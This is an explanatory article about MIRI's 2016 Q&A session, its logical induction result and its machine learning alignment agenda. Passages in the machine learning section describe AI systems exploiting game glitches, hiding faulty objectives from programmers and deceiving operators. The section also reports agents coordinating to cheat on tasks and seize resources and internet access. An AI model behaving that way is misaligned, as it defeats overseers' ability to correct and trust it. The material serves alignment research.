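# MIRI's 2016 "Ask MIRI Anything" session on the Effective Altruism Forum

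## The session and MIRI in October 2016

"Ask MIRI Anything" was a public question-and-answer session that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 October 2016. MIRI was then a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researched how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe once they become smarter than people. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out where money and working time do the most good. Readers posted questions as comments, and MIRI's staff replied. Topics included the institute's mathematics, its working hours and the moral standing of animals.

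MIRI opened the thread on 11 October so that questions could collect overnight, and its staff began answering at 10:04 the next morning, Pacific time (MIRI, 2016). They marked their closing note 10:55pm, probably a slip for 10:55am, so the live session probably lasted just under an hour rather than nearly thirteen. The staff promised a few more answers the following day. The thread received 77 comments, including arguments between readers.

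MIRI named the same five likely participants in its opening post and in a notice on its own blog (MIRI, 2016). Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote the most answers. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, dealt with hiring and the institute's daily operations, and Rob Bensinger, who managed research communications, took most of the questions about ethics, outreach and outside opinion. The other two were Jessica Taylor, a full-time research fellow, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a research associate, which at MIRI meant a contractor.

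Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known researcher, was not on the list, but readers asked whether his colleagues shared his views on animal consciousness, what had become of his old proposal for the ultimate goals of an AI, and whether he was writing a book with the podcaster Sam Harris. Bensinger and Bourgon answered for him, so his opinions appear in the thread only secondhand.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

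Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI described an early assumption that an intelligence greater than ours would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped the assumption once he looked into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "the Friendly AI problem", the problem of getting a very capable machine to behave well when it won't do so on its own.

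From about 2006 to 2012, the institute put most of its effort not into mathematics but into building communities of people who cared about risks to human survival and about clear reasoning in general. It ran the Singularity Summit conference and taught courses in rationality. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the two agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid public confusion. MIRI (2013) announced the new name at the end of January.

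MIRI changed its name because of a branding problem, but its work also changed soon afterwards. After three months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had already taken over the rationality courses. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), a notice for the new website, described the change as one from "movement-building" to technical research.

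One reader in 2016 asked how that shift had gone. Bensinger replied that the research half had gone well. MIRI had added two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, and his rough guess was that staff now spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. He said total outreach was probably still rising, but its share of MIRI's work was shrinking as the research team grew. MIRI was still small. In a fundraising post for MIRI a few days before the session, Soares counted seven technical research staff, excluding himself, and seven research contractors, on a budget of about $1.75 million for the year.

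Soares was fairly new to leading MIRI. His predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, had led the institute through the 2013 turn and then left for the charity evaluator GiveWell. *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reported that the board had backed Soares unanimously, with a start date of 1 June 2015.

### Alignment, AGI and the two research agendas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can reason and plan across most domains at human level or above. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend. The term "AI alignment" was recent in 2016. MIRI had long used the term "Friendly AI", and Soares recalled, though he was not quite certain, that the replacement came from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

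In the fundraising case, Soares made four claims to explain why the problem is hard. First, the objective people give an advanced AI system will probably not match what they really want, because no one can write down every detail of human values and designers must approximate. Second, a system pursuing an approximate objective is likely to end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with the real one. Third, AI systems can become so much more intelligent than humans that they would probably win such a conflict. Fourth, nobody can say when this will happen. It might take 15 years or 150, and progress is likely to speed up near the end and leave little time to change course. The first three claims explain the danger, and Soares gave the fourth as the reason for starting early.

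Alignment in this sense leaves open whose intentions count. When a reader asked whose values MIRI would teach a friendly AGI if it built one tomorrow, Bensinger said that MIRI was first trying to make sure future developers could align an AGI with its operators' interests at all. He expected early systems to put off the hard moral questions as far as possible.

By October 2016 MIRI was dividing its research time between two programmes. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein drafted the first, the agent foundations agenda, in 2014, when they were the institute's only full-time researchers; Soares was the main author. The agenda concerns the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making. Its aim is to work out what it would mean for a system to reason well about the world, itself and other reasoners, before considering how to run such a system on a real computer.

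The second, the machine learning agenda, is the 2016 paper "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Taylor led it and was its main author, with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. It is about how one could align AGI if AGI resembles present-day machine learning, in which a program learns from data or feedback instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

One reader took the new programme as a sign that MIRI's strategy had "changed dramatically". Soares disagreed, saying that new researchers had arrived with their own views and written them up, and that the strategy was still to do research MIRI thought others would not do. Both descriptions fit the facts he gave, since the purpose had stayed the same but half of the research team had moved to different problems. MIRI listed the move among its biggest news of the year.

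That list, in the opening post, had two other items. One was logical induction, a method MIRI had developed for giving mathematical statements reasonable probabilities before anyone has proved or refuted them. Soares, Taylor and Benson-Tilsen all co-wrote the paper on it, and MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) put the result first, as the month's big announcement. The other item was "a review and a $500k grant" from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The review was largely critical, though a reader of the opening post alone could have taken it for praise. Soares had acknowledged the criticism in the fundraising case, where he wrote that the grant was not a full endorsement and that the two organisations disagreed about MIRI's research approach.

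### The session of June 2015

Several of the 2016 answers draw on an earlier session, which Soares held alone. MIRI (2015) advertised it at the end of his first blog post as director. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* ("ask me anything"), Soares (2015) took questions from 3 to 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 June 2015, ten days into the job. He answered more than thirty questions, and the thread reached 128 comments.

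The exchange that mattered most later was about what MIRI hoped to achieve in five years. Soares first joked that the answer was Friendly AI, since the question had said "hope" rather than "expect". His serious answer was a "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI is an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an optimal general intelligence under simplifying assumptions. In theories of this type, the reasoner is larger than the environment it reasons about, which is impossible for a real machine. A naturalised version would describe good reasoning by a system smaller than the world it has to understand.

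To show how far off this was, Soares used a deliberately simple goal, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He said he would not know how to write a program that did this, even with unlimited computing power. Part of the difficulty is specifying what the goal refers to. The designer might define diamond as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, and the system might then discover a deeper physics in which the basic objects are protons and neutrons. It would have to recognize that the designer's "carbon" means atoms with six protons, rather than search the universe for something else that matched the original definition better.

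In 2015, Soares called five years a "wildly optimistic" timeline for the full theory and said he would be thrilled by concrete progress in any one of the areas it needed. In 2016, he recalled having named five big open problems and counted logical induction, which his colleague Scott Garrabrant had developed in the meantime, as serious progress on two of them, perhaps three. He also said he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if it had not produced results of this quality within five years. Soares had therefore stated a standard of success before the result existed, which is rare in this kind of material. The standard is loose, though, and Soares both set it and judged that MIRI had met it.

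In 2015, a reader asked Soares whether MIRI's ideas might help someone else build a dangerous AI. Soares granted that a good formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but nobody has had time to work out) would quite likely bring AGI closer. He would still prefer ten years that ended in systems with solid foundations to twenty years, with nineteen spent on hacks and one on patches. His argument depends on his belief that the default path leads almost entirely to unfriendly AI, so that faster progress mostly brings forward losses that were coming anyway. Someone who thought the default outcome was less certain would have much less reason to share his preference.

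He gave a 90% interval of 5 to 80 years for the arrival of AGI, barring a global catastrophe.

### The thread as evidence

MIRI held the 2016 session during a fundraiser that ran from 16 September to 31 October with a basic target of $750,000. The opening post listed questions about MIRI's plans and funding gap as one purpose of the event, and the staff closed by reminding readers that the fundraiser was still open. Everyone who answered therefore had a reason to present MIRI as a good use of money, so their admissions of weakness deserve more trust than their general optimism. When asked how a layman should judge MIRI's work, Bensinger included in his list of indicators that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found some of its results unimpressive. Soares suggested that the year's biggest mistake might have been his own muddled explanations to Open Philanthropy.

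The audience was friendly, and MIRI had chosen it partly for that reason. A reader asked why the session was not on Reddit, where far more people would have seen it. Bensinger answered that effective altruists shared much of MIRI's knowledge, priorities and style of thinking, so staff could skip much of what they would have to explain elsewhere. MIRI (2016) also advertised the session on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. Some of the questions were still difficult, including one about what would make the staff give up on MIRI. But the most sustained criticism that month came from Gregory Lewis, who had missed the session and commented under the fundraising post. Soares told him he had hoped for more questions like that in the session.

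Some questions got no reply in the thread. One was about the deliberate misuse of AI, as opposed to accidents. Two others were about what MIRI would do if there were credible evidence that Google would build AGI within five years, or if strong AI were a year away and the safety problem unsolved. These are uncomfortable questions for an institute devoted to long-range theory, though the staff may just have run out of time to answer them. Taylor did answer a milder version, with a horizon of twenty years.

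Some answers left out the reasoning behind them. Soares said he expected universities and companies to leave certain important kinds of research undone, which is the central premise of MIRI's strategy. He also said he did not expect to explain his model in full. Under the fundraising post, he wrote that MIRI's public output on a related topic, research for less optimistic scenarios, lagged behind its private work. Outsiders could learn from the thread what MIRI's staff believed, but they could not check the reasoning on points like these.

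The staff also did not always speak for the institute. Benson-Tilsen began his account of MIRI's main contributions with "In my current view", Soares described his published comments on the dispute with Open Philanthropy as his own perspective, and Bensinger said that MIRI had no consensus on which animals have subjective experience. One reader, worried by forceful moral statements that senior staff had made on social media, asked whether these were MIRI's position. Soares said that nobody should read posts on personal accounts as official or consensus views unless they were marked as such. He added that an AI project that needed a research team free of moral failings to succeed would be doomed, and should change its approach to alignment.

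## Agent foundations research and the logical induction result

MIRI's main result of 2016, logical induction, came from its agent foundations agenda. In their answers, the staff describe the result and the way of working that led to it.

### The research method

A reader asked what makes an ideal MIRI researcher. Taylor described someone who can think about a thorny philosophical problem, isolate parts of it and state them mathematically. Her example was logical uncertainty. The researchers started with the vague question of how to reason about a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. They turned their ideas about good reasoning into formal requirements and proved that some things were possible and others impossible. Eventually they found an algorithm that met many of the requirements at once.

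*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists seventeen such requirements, most of them from earlier writers. One is that a computer must be able to carry out the method. Another is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the statements a reasoner rates at 30% should turn out to be true. Gaifman, who worked on probability and logic in the 1960s, wanted a reasoner's confidence in a general law to approach certainty as it checks more and more of the instances. No computable method can meet Gaifman's requirement and also produce beliefs that are logically consistent in the long run, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's.

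In its review of the year, MIRI (2017) wrote that Garrabrant had split logical uncertainty into two smaller problems in earlier work, and then found a single criterion that solved both. Bourgon wrote in the thread that the idea came to Garrabrant on his walk to work.

Taylor said that MIRI typically asked, "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" Most AI researchers ask instead how to build a practical system that achieves Y. For example, MIRI might ask how people could safely reach some concrete goal using an extremely powerful reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to get a high score. Researchers can work on this without knowing how the system works internally, which was useful in 2016, when nobody knew which kind of AI would lead to AGI.

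In the post *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI explained how it chose its problems. It looked for tasks people could not do even in a far simpler form, such as with a planet-sized computer and a trivial goal. From these it kept the problems that mathematicians could work on now, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. One example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with enough power could play it perfectly, and 46 years later Deep Blue beat the world champion. MIRI concluded that anyone who cannot say how to write a program for an arbitrarily large computer is probably missing some basic concepts and is not ready to write the practical version.

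The chess example also shows a weakness in the plan, because it spans forty-six years and Soares's own range for the arrival of AGI started at five. MIRI also acknowledged that researchers were already making neural networks more capable without a theory of why they worked. In 2015 Soares had said the research might turn out not to matter if the theory came too late, or if people built a safe AGI without understanding why it was safe. He did not think the second was likely enough "to bet the universe on".

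Soares was more confident in answering another objection, that research of this kind gets no feedback. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had written a formal definition of an agent that was meant to be indifferent between certain outcomes, and Fallenstein found a way to blackmail it. Soares considered a proof that an idea doesn't work to be about as concrete as feedback gets. Such a proof is good feedback on whether a model does what its designer intended, but it doesn't show whether the model captures anything important about real AI systems, which was the point MIRI's critics disputed.

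### Design, not proof

MIRI's papers contain many theorems, and some readers assumed that the institute wanted to prove an AI safe. One of them pointed out that a proof would not help anyone choose the right goal, and might guarantee only that a machine would still be making paperclips after a billion generations of self-improvement. Soares replied that MIRI was not really researching "provable AI" and that he was not sure what the term would mean. MIRI studied model systems that prove things as part of their reasoning, which is different from proving things about the systems themselves. He doubted that AGI teams could ever prove much about how well a system would work in practice, though he expected them to get decent statistical guarantees.

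Another reader jokingly asked whether the staff would rather prove the friendliness of a hundred duck-sized horse AIs or one horse-sized duck AI. Benson-Tilsen chose the duck, then answered seriously that the main difficulty was design rather than verification. He said researchers first have to work out which properties an aligned system should have and what those properties assume about the world, and then design a system that has them. He thought that answering these questions in formal detail would get researchers most of the way to a design, and that proofs were useful mainly for showing that a proposal was flawed.

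Open Philanthropy's review had summed up one line of the research as the belief that robust reasoning will closely resemble logical reasoning. MIRI said in a written reply that this did not quite capture its thinking, and that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers already knew this. It said logic was a tool for studying the AI systems it had in mind, which did not need to resemble theorem-provers any more than people do.

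### The five open problems

Soares's five open problems from 2015, as he listed them in the 2016 session, were:

- How can a reasoner with limited time reach probabilities for unproved logical statements that become good in the long run?
- Given a model that predicts the world and a measure of how good each outcome is, which of the available actions is best?
- How can a system learn about an environment that it is itself part of?
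- How can a goal keep referring to the right things in the world when the system's picture of the world is realistic and changes?
- How can a reasoner draw conclusions about the behaviour of something smarter than itself?

Some of these problems are harder than they sound. The second requires more than picking the option with the highest score, because to compare its options, a system has to work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. If the system is a deterministic program, its output is already a logical fact, so it has to work out what would follow from something impossible. The fourth problem underlies Soares's diamond example. MIRI explained that the known methods that work with unlimited computing power treat each hypothesis about the world as a black box and use only the observations it predicts. A system meant to make diamond would have to look inside the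 hypothesis to find the carbon atoms.

Most of the five belong to what *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls highly reliable agent design. The agenda's other two parts concern systems that tolerate human error and systems that learn what people value.

### How logical induction works

MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* gives the example of a reasoner that knows a program but not its output, and so is uncertain about something it could settle just by thinking for longer. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in logic every statement implies a true mathematical one. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, so people and computers with limited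 time need a different standard.

Garrabrant and colleagues based their proposed standard on a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so 50 cents means 50%. A slow theorem-prover adds new theorems to a list every day. Good prices reflect what the theorem-prover will find long before it finds it.

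A trader in this market is a rule that takes the day's prices and returns a set of purchases and sales. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed bound, where "possible" means consistent with what the theorem-prover has established so far. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it, and any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

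The criterion is a weaker form of an old argument for probability theory, which says that a rational person's betting odds should never let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. Following this rule strictly requires knowing all of logic, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the bettor doesn't can take the bettor's money. Garrabrant and colleagues required only that the odds prevent unlimited gains by strategies that a computer can work out quickly.

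They also proved that a computer can produce such prices. For any single trader, one can find prices at which the trader does not want to buy or sell. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adding more each day, and finds such prices for the combined trader. This works only if trades change smoothly as prices change. For example, a trader that bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price.

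### An example with the digits of pi

Suppose a market keeps pricing statements of the form "this far-off digit of pi is a 7" at $0.20, and no fast method can predict the digits. About one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells one share on each of 1,000 digits collects $200. When the theorem-prover gets to those digits, the trader pays $1 for each 7, or about $100, which leaves a profit of about $100, or $0.10 a share.

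The trader also has to limit its losses, because a run of sevens could be expensive. It can risk only a small part of its funds at a time and wait for the theorem-prover to settle old bets before making new ones. If the price stays at $0.20, its funds will grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. The price can't stay at $0.05 either, because a buyer would pay $50 for 1,000 shares and get back about $100. Only a price that settles at $0.10 gives neither buyers nor sellers a steady profit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a result of this kind, showing that if late digits of pi are hard to predict, a logical inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows.

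The same reasoning gives many other results. If a price kept swinging between high and low forever, a trader could buy low and sell high without end, so every price must eventually settle. If a fast program produced a stream of true statements that were slow to prove, a trader could buy them all cheaply and wait, so the market must eventually give the program's statements high prices before they are proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compared this to the mathematician Hardy judging Ramanujan's unproved claims. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before anyone proved it.

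Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen requirements, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it. Ten others followed from those two, which is the best argument that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning. But these guarantees apply only in the long run, so a market could misprice the digits of pi for a million days and still meet the criterion if it eventually got them right. The algorithm also wastes computing power and has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

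### Trusting one's own future beliefs

The most relevant result for AI safety is about self-trust. An AI system that improves itself or builds a successor has to rely on reasoning that it hasn't done yet and can't check in advance. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents any consistent system that can do basic arithmetic from doing this in the natural way, which is to believe "whatever I will prove is true". If such a system proves "if I can prove A, then A is true", it can already prove A. A system that proved this implication for every A would therefore prove every A, including the false ones.

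A logical inductor can have a weaker kind of trust, which Benson-Tilsen described in the thread as the belief that a statement is probably true if one's future self will be confident of it. This replaces "proves" with "assigns high probability to", and "true" with "probably true". For example, if the reasoner learned that its price for statement A would later be above $0.90, its price today should rise to about $0.90 or more.

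Even this needs one adjustment, because of sentences that refer to themselves. One example is "tomorrow my price will be below $0.80". If the reasoner learns that tomorrow's price will be above $0.80, the sentence must be false, so today's price should fall to almost nothing instead of rising. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the reasoner slightly blurred information about its future prices instead of exact prices, which let them prove the self-trust theorem. The market can still price self-referring sentences. When sentences state that their own price on a given day will be below $0.80, the market's prices for them approach $0.80.

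MIRI had earlier approached self-trust through theorem-proving software, in a paper on making a proof system called HOL reason about itself. When a reader asked whether there would be a follow-up, a staff member replied that MIRI was running an experiment to try to build a small simulated world inside HOL. The world would contain a reasoner that had access to the world's source code and used HOL to reason about the world and itself. The aim was to see whether all the parts could work together and to find out what went wrong in practice. MIRI did not report a result in its reviews of 2016 and 2017.

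### Soares's verdict and the forecasts

Soares credited logical induction with serious progress on two, or perhaps three, of the five problems, but did not say which. MIRI (2017) reported sizable progress on logical uncertainty and learning from inside an environment, which it treated as one area, and surprising progress on reasoning about smarter systems, so he probably meant these three. MIRI had planned to spend less time on the last of them in 2016 because it had seen no major advance there for years.

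When a reader asked how the logical induction result had changed his strategy, he said that it "isn't that big a result" and that it was not a tool for aligning AI systems. It had made him more confident in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and methods, but his plans had already assumed that these were good. Logical induction answered an old question about reasoning. MIRI believed that better answers to such questions would help with alignment later, but the result itself is not evidence for that belief.

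A reader asked for "crisp predictions" about how the paper would be received, and a member of MIRI's staff offered two. The first was a 70% chance that at least 40% of machine learning researchers who consider AIXI (Hutter's equation for an ideal intelligence) a useful theory would, after a couple of hours with the paper, find logical induction at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The second was that about half of the mathematicians interested in both Bayesian probability and Gödel's incompleteness theorem would find the result quite interesting after a similar amount of time. The staff member was unsure of these numbers and had deliberately kept them low because people find most things uninteresting.

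Nobody can score these forecasts as they stand, because neither has a deadline, the second has no probability, and people can't measure "a third as interesting". Scoring them would also take a survey of people who fit the description and had spent the two hours. Open Philanthropy did receive a very favourable review of the paper in 2017, but it reflected only one reviewer's opinion. A forecast of how many outside researchers would publish work building on logical induction by 2020 would have been less interesting to make but much easier to check.

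### Progress after 2016

MIRI did score other forecasts by Soares. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) listed his predictions for each research area, on a scale from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"), alongside MIRI's estimates of its actual progress. MIRI (2018) added the results for 2017.

| Year | Logical uncertainty: predicted | Logical uncertainty: achieved | Smarter reasoners: predicted | Smarter reasoners: achieved |
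| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2016 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

MIRI graded its own work, and each score depends on the year's largest single result, so ten modest results score the same as one. The table follows the 2017 posts, but the 2018 review gives both 2016 predictions as 3, possibly because MIRI had reorganised its categories in the meantime. The achieved scores are the same in all the posts, and the score for logical uncertainty fell from 5 to 2 in the year after the breakthrough. Soares had predicted fewer new public results in 2017, because of how the researchers would divide their time and how hard he expected progress to be in each area. MIRI was also starting to keep more of its research private, as part of a wider change of strategy.

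Work on logical induction continued on a smaller scale. A 2017 result showed that logical inductors with access to each other's prices each do at least as well as the other, in a technical sense. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, adapted the methods to ordinary sequence prediction, which doesn't involve logic. MIRI's decision theory researchers began using probabilities where they had previously used proofs. Benson-Tilsen had already said in the 2016 thread that some model agents built on logical inductors learned sensible beliefs about their own actions.

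In 2017 Garrabrant also reorganised the agenda into four problems, which he and Abram Demski later introduced under the name "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, as any real machine is. According to MIRI, the four problems are decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Embedded world-models absorbed logical uncertainty and learning from inside an environment. Robust delegation covers trust in smarter successors and ways of pointing a system at the right goal. Subsystem alignment, which was new, is about parts of a system that end up working towards their own goals. It grew partly out of worries that a powerful enough learning method could produce such parts by accident.

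Ten years after the session, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. It also suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so within a given time it either finds a proof or doesn't. A logical inductor could give FairBot a probability that its opponent will cooperate while it is still searching for a proof.

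Other recent papers are less directly connected. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), about a type of learning problem, cites Demski and Garrabrant's introduction to embedded agency. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) is about the limits of computable methods for assigning probabilities to logical statements and draws on some of the same older literature as the 2016 paper, including Gaifman's work. Little recent research seems to develop logical induction itself, and there is no sign that anyone uses it to build or align AI systems.

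## The machine learning agenda and the plan for influencing AI development

Taylor and her colleagues planned the machine learning agenda around a deadline, whereas the agent foundations agenda had none. A reader had asked how MIRI's research could matter if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, perhaps because developers scaled up deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data. "Transformative AI" was Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

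Taylor replied that her team had imagined almost exactly this case. As a planning scenario, they had asked what research they would do if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and be similar in kind to deep learning. She added that the paper does not state this assumption. In a 2016 talk, included in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), she called it "plausible" that AGI would share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

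### The eight problems

Much of the agenda concerns task-directed AGI, a general system that carries out limited tasks and does not pursue open-ended goals. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the example of a team that asks an AI system to plan a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies. It would be unhappy with a plan to spread robotic laboratories that ran experiments quickly but damaged the biosphere. Researchers can try to state the goal more accurately, which MIRI called value specification. They can also try to build systems that do little harm when the stated goal is slightly wrong, which MIRI called error tolerance. The paper sets out eight problems of these two kinds:

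- Inductive ambiguity identification: how can a system notice that its training data don't settle a new case, and ask a person?
- Robust human imitation: how can a system copy people who are doing complex and difficult tasks?
- Informed oversight: how can developers train a system to act in ways that help its overseer judge its work?
- Generalizable environmental goals: how can a system pursue goals about the world itself, rather than about what its sensors report?
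- Conservative concepts: how can a system learn a concept that leaves out strange borderline examples?
- Impact measures: what kind of penalty would make a system avoid unnecessary side effects?
- Mild optimization: how can a system stop once it has achieved its goal well enough?
- Averting instrumental incentives: how can developers build a system that has no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources?

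MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, linked the first three problems to systems that act on what their users want in the short term and so have less autonomy.

Taylor and her co-authors wanted solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any in 2016, which excluded methods that relied on the system never discovering some fact. They gave the example of a program that learns to maximise its score in a video game. It will exploit a glitch if it finds one, and a more capable program is better at finding glitches. Similarly, a system that knew its programmers would correct a faulty objective would have a reason to hide the fault.

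Ten years later, there are real examples of some of this behaviour. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

### Mild optimization

Suppose someone tells a very capable system to make 1,000 paperclips. The goal is modest, but the system still pursues it as hard as possible. After making the paperclips, it uses every resource it can find to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors are working.

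The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a system could accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Taylor and colleagues pointed out a flaw, which Bostrom also acknowledged. If the task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would count as good enough.

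Taylor had proposed an alternative in 2015, the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best few per cent of its possible actions. Suppose a person is equally likely to write down any of 10,000 plans, and the one with the highest chance of success is a disaster, such as seizing the power grid to keep the paperclip machines running. A system that looks for the best plan will always choose the disaster. Choosing at random from all 10,000 would almost always avoid it, but most of the plans chosen would be poor. A quantilizer set to 1% chooses at random from the best 100 plans, so its risk of disaster is 1 in 100.

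Choosing from a smaller fraction of the best plans makes the typical plan better but raises the risk of disaster. With the best 0.1%, or 10 plans, the risk rises to 1 in 10. With the best 10%, or 1,000 plans, it falls to 1 in 1,000. In general, if a fraction *r* of the original plans are disasters and the quantilizer chooses from the best fraction *q*, the risk is at most *r*/*q*, even if nobody knows in advance which plans are the disasters.

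Taylor and her co-authors called finding a suitable starting set of plans the main problem with quantilizers. The set has to be safe to choose from at random, but its best 1% also has to be good enough to do the job. If 200 of the 10,000 plans were disasters and all of them scored well, the best 100 could all be disasters, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Repeated use is another problem, because a system that took a separate 1% risk on each of 100 decisions would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

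### The twenty-year estimate in 2026

Taylor said she agreed with Open Philanthropy that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. To look for signs of it, she would consider how well algorithms did on tasks that need different abilities, how much that depended on programmers adjusting them for each task, how much they would benefit from better hardware, and whether many credible researchers thought transformative AI was close.

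Most of these signs have now appeared. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien noted that in 2025 AI agents were automating software tasks lasting hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had the hacking ability of a nation state. An OpenAI model also solved a famous open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continued, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but might not. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI wrote that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human in the next year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

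Taylor's estimate was a lower bound, so these events don't contradict it. But anyone who treated 10% as the actual probability would have planned mostly for slower AI progress. Her choice of scenario has held up better than the number, since the AI systems of 2026 are based on deep learning.

### Whether the research was neglected

MIRI's plan for influencing AI development depended on three claims: that universities and companies would leave some important research undone, that MIRI could do that research, and that the people who built AGI would use the results.

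A reader questioned the first claim, asking why an institute that looked for work others would not prioritise was moving into machine learning. Taylor answered that the topics MIRI spent most effort on were "currently quite neglected". She accepted that other people might have got to some of them anyway, perhaps much later, but thought other considerations outweighed this. If AGI comes soon, she argued, the world will have done less safety research by then, so work that helps in that case is more neglected. Machine learning systems are also concrete, so they are easier to think about, and good early research could give other people something to build on. She also said she would find it hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how to train a system with feedback.

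Her point about short timelines is the best of these, but it changes the argument. It supports working on machine learning even if many others do too, because there might still not be enough research in time. Soares had made a stronger claim that August in a strategy post, MIRI (2016), where he wrote that without MIRI, the most long-term and poorly understood parts of the problem would be "almost entirely neglected".

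The agenda paper gives some reason to doubt this for machine learning. Taylor and her co-authors wrote that many of the eight areas were already attracting interest from the wider field. They credited Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI by October 2016, with many of the initial ideas, and especially with influencing the problems of informed oversight and human imitation. Researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford had also recently published a list, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which overlapped with MIRI's. MIRI's list was broader and gave more space to new research directions, so it probably added something, but at least some of the work already interested people in industry.

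### Progress and the odds of success

Soares's yearly scores give some evidence on the second claim, that MIRI could do the research. MIRI counted most of the machine learning agenda as error tolerance or value specification. On its five-point scale, Soares predicted a 3 in both areas for 2016, but MIRI reported a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification. These low scores don't prove much, because the programme was only a few months old. His prediction of only a 1 in each area for 2017 is stronger evidence.

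A reader asked what would make the staff give up on MIRI. Benson-Tilsen said MIRI's main contributions were research that others would not do, help in steering universities and companies towards alignment, and knowledge about how to reduce AI risk. He would give up on MIRI if its research were weak and it were steering the field no better than it was in 2016. If other people were already doing all the important safety research, he would consider MIRI much less crucial, unless it moved to something still neglected. He would probably do something different if steering the field looked too hard, the research was too slow and he thought little time was left.

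Soares said he might change his mind if he learned that universities and companies would fill the gaps by default, or if he learned both that MIRI's research path was doomed and that its staff could not usefully apply their skills to anything else. MIRI later lost hope in its main research but found other work to do.

Soares guessed that humanity had a "fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars". He also considered a narrower goal for MIRI, which was to make sure that the first AGI designs would be easy to align. He said the odds of achieving this were not "stellar" but were higher than 1%.

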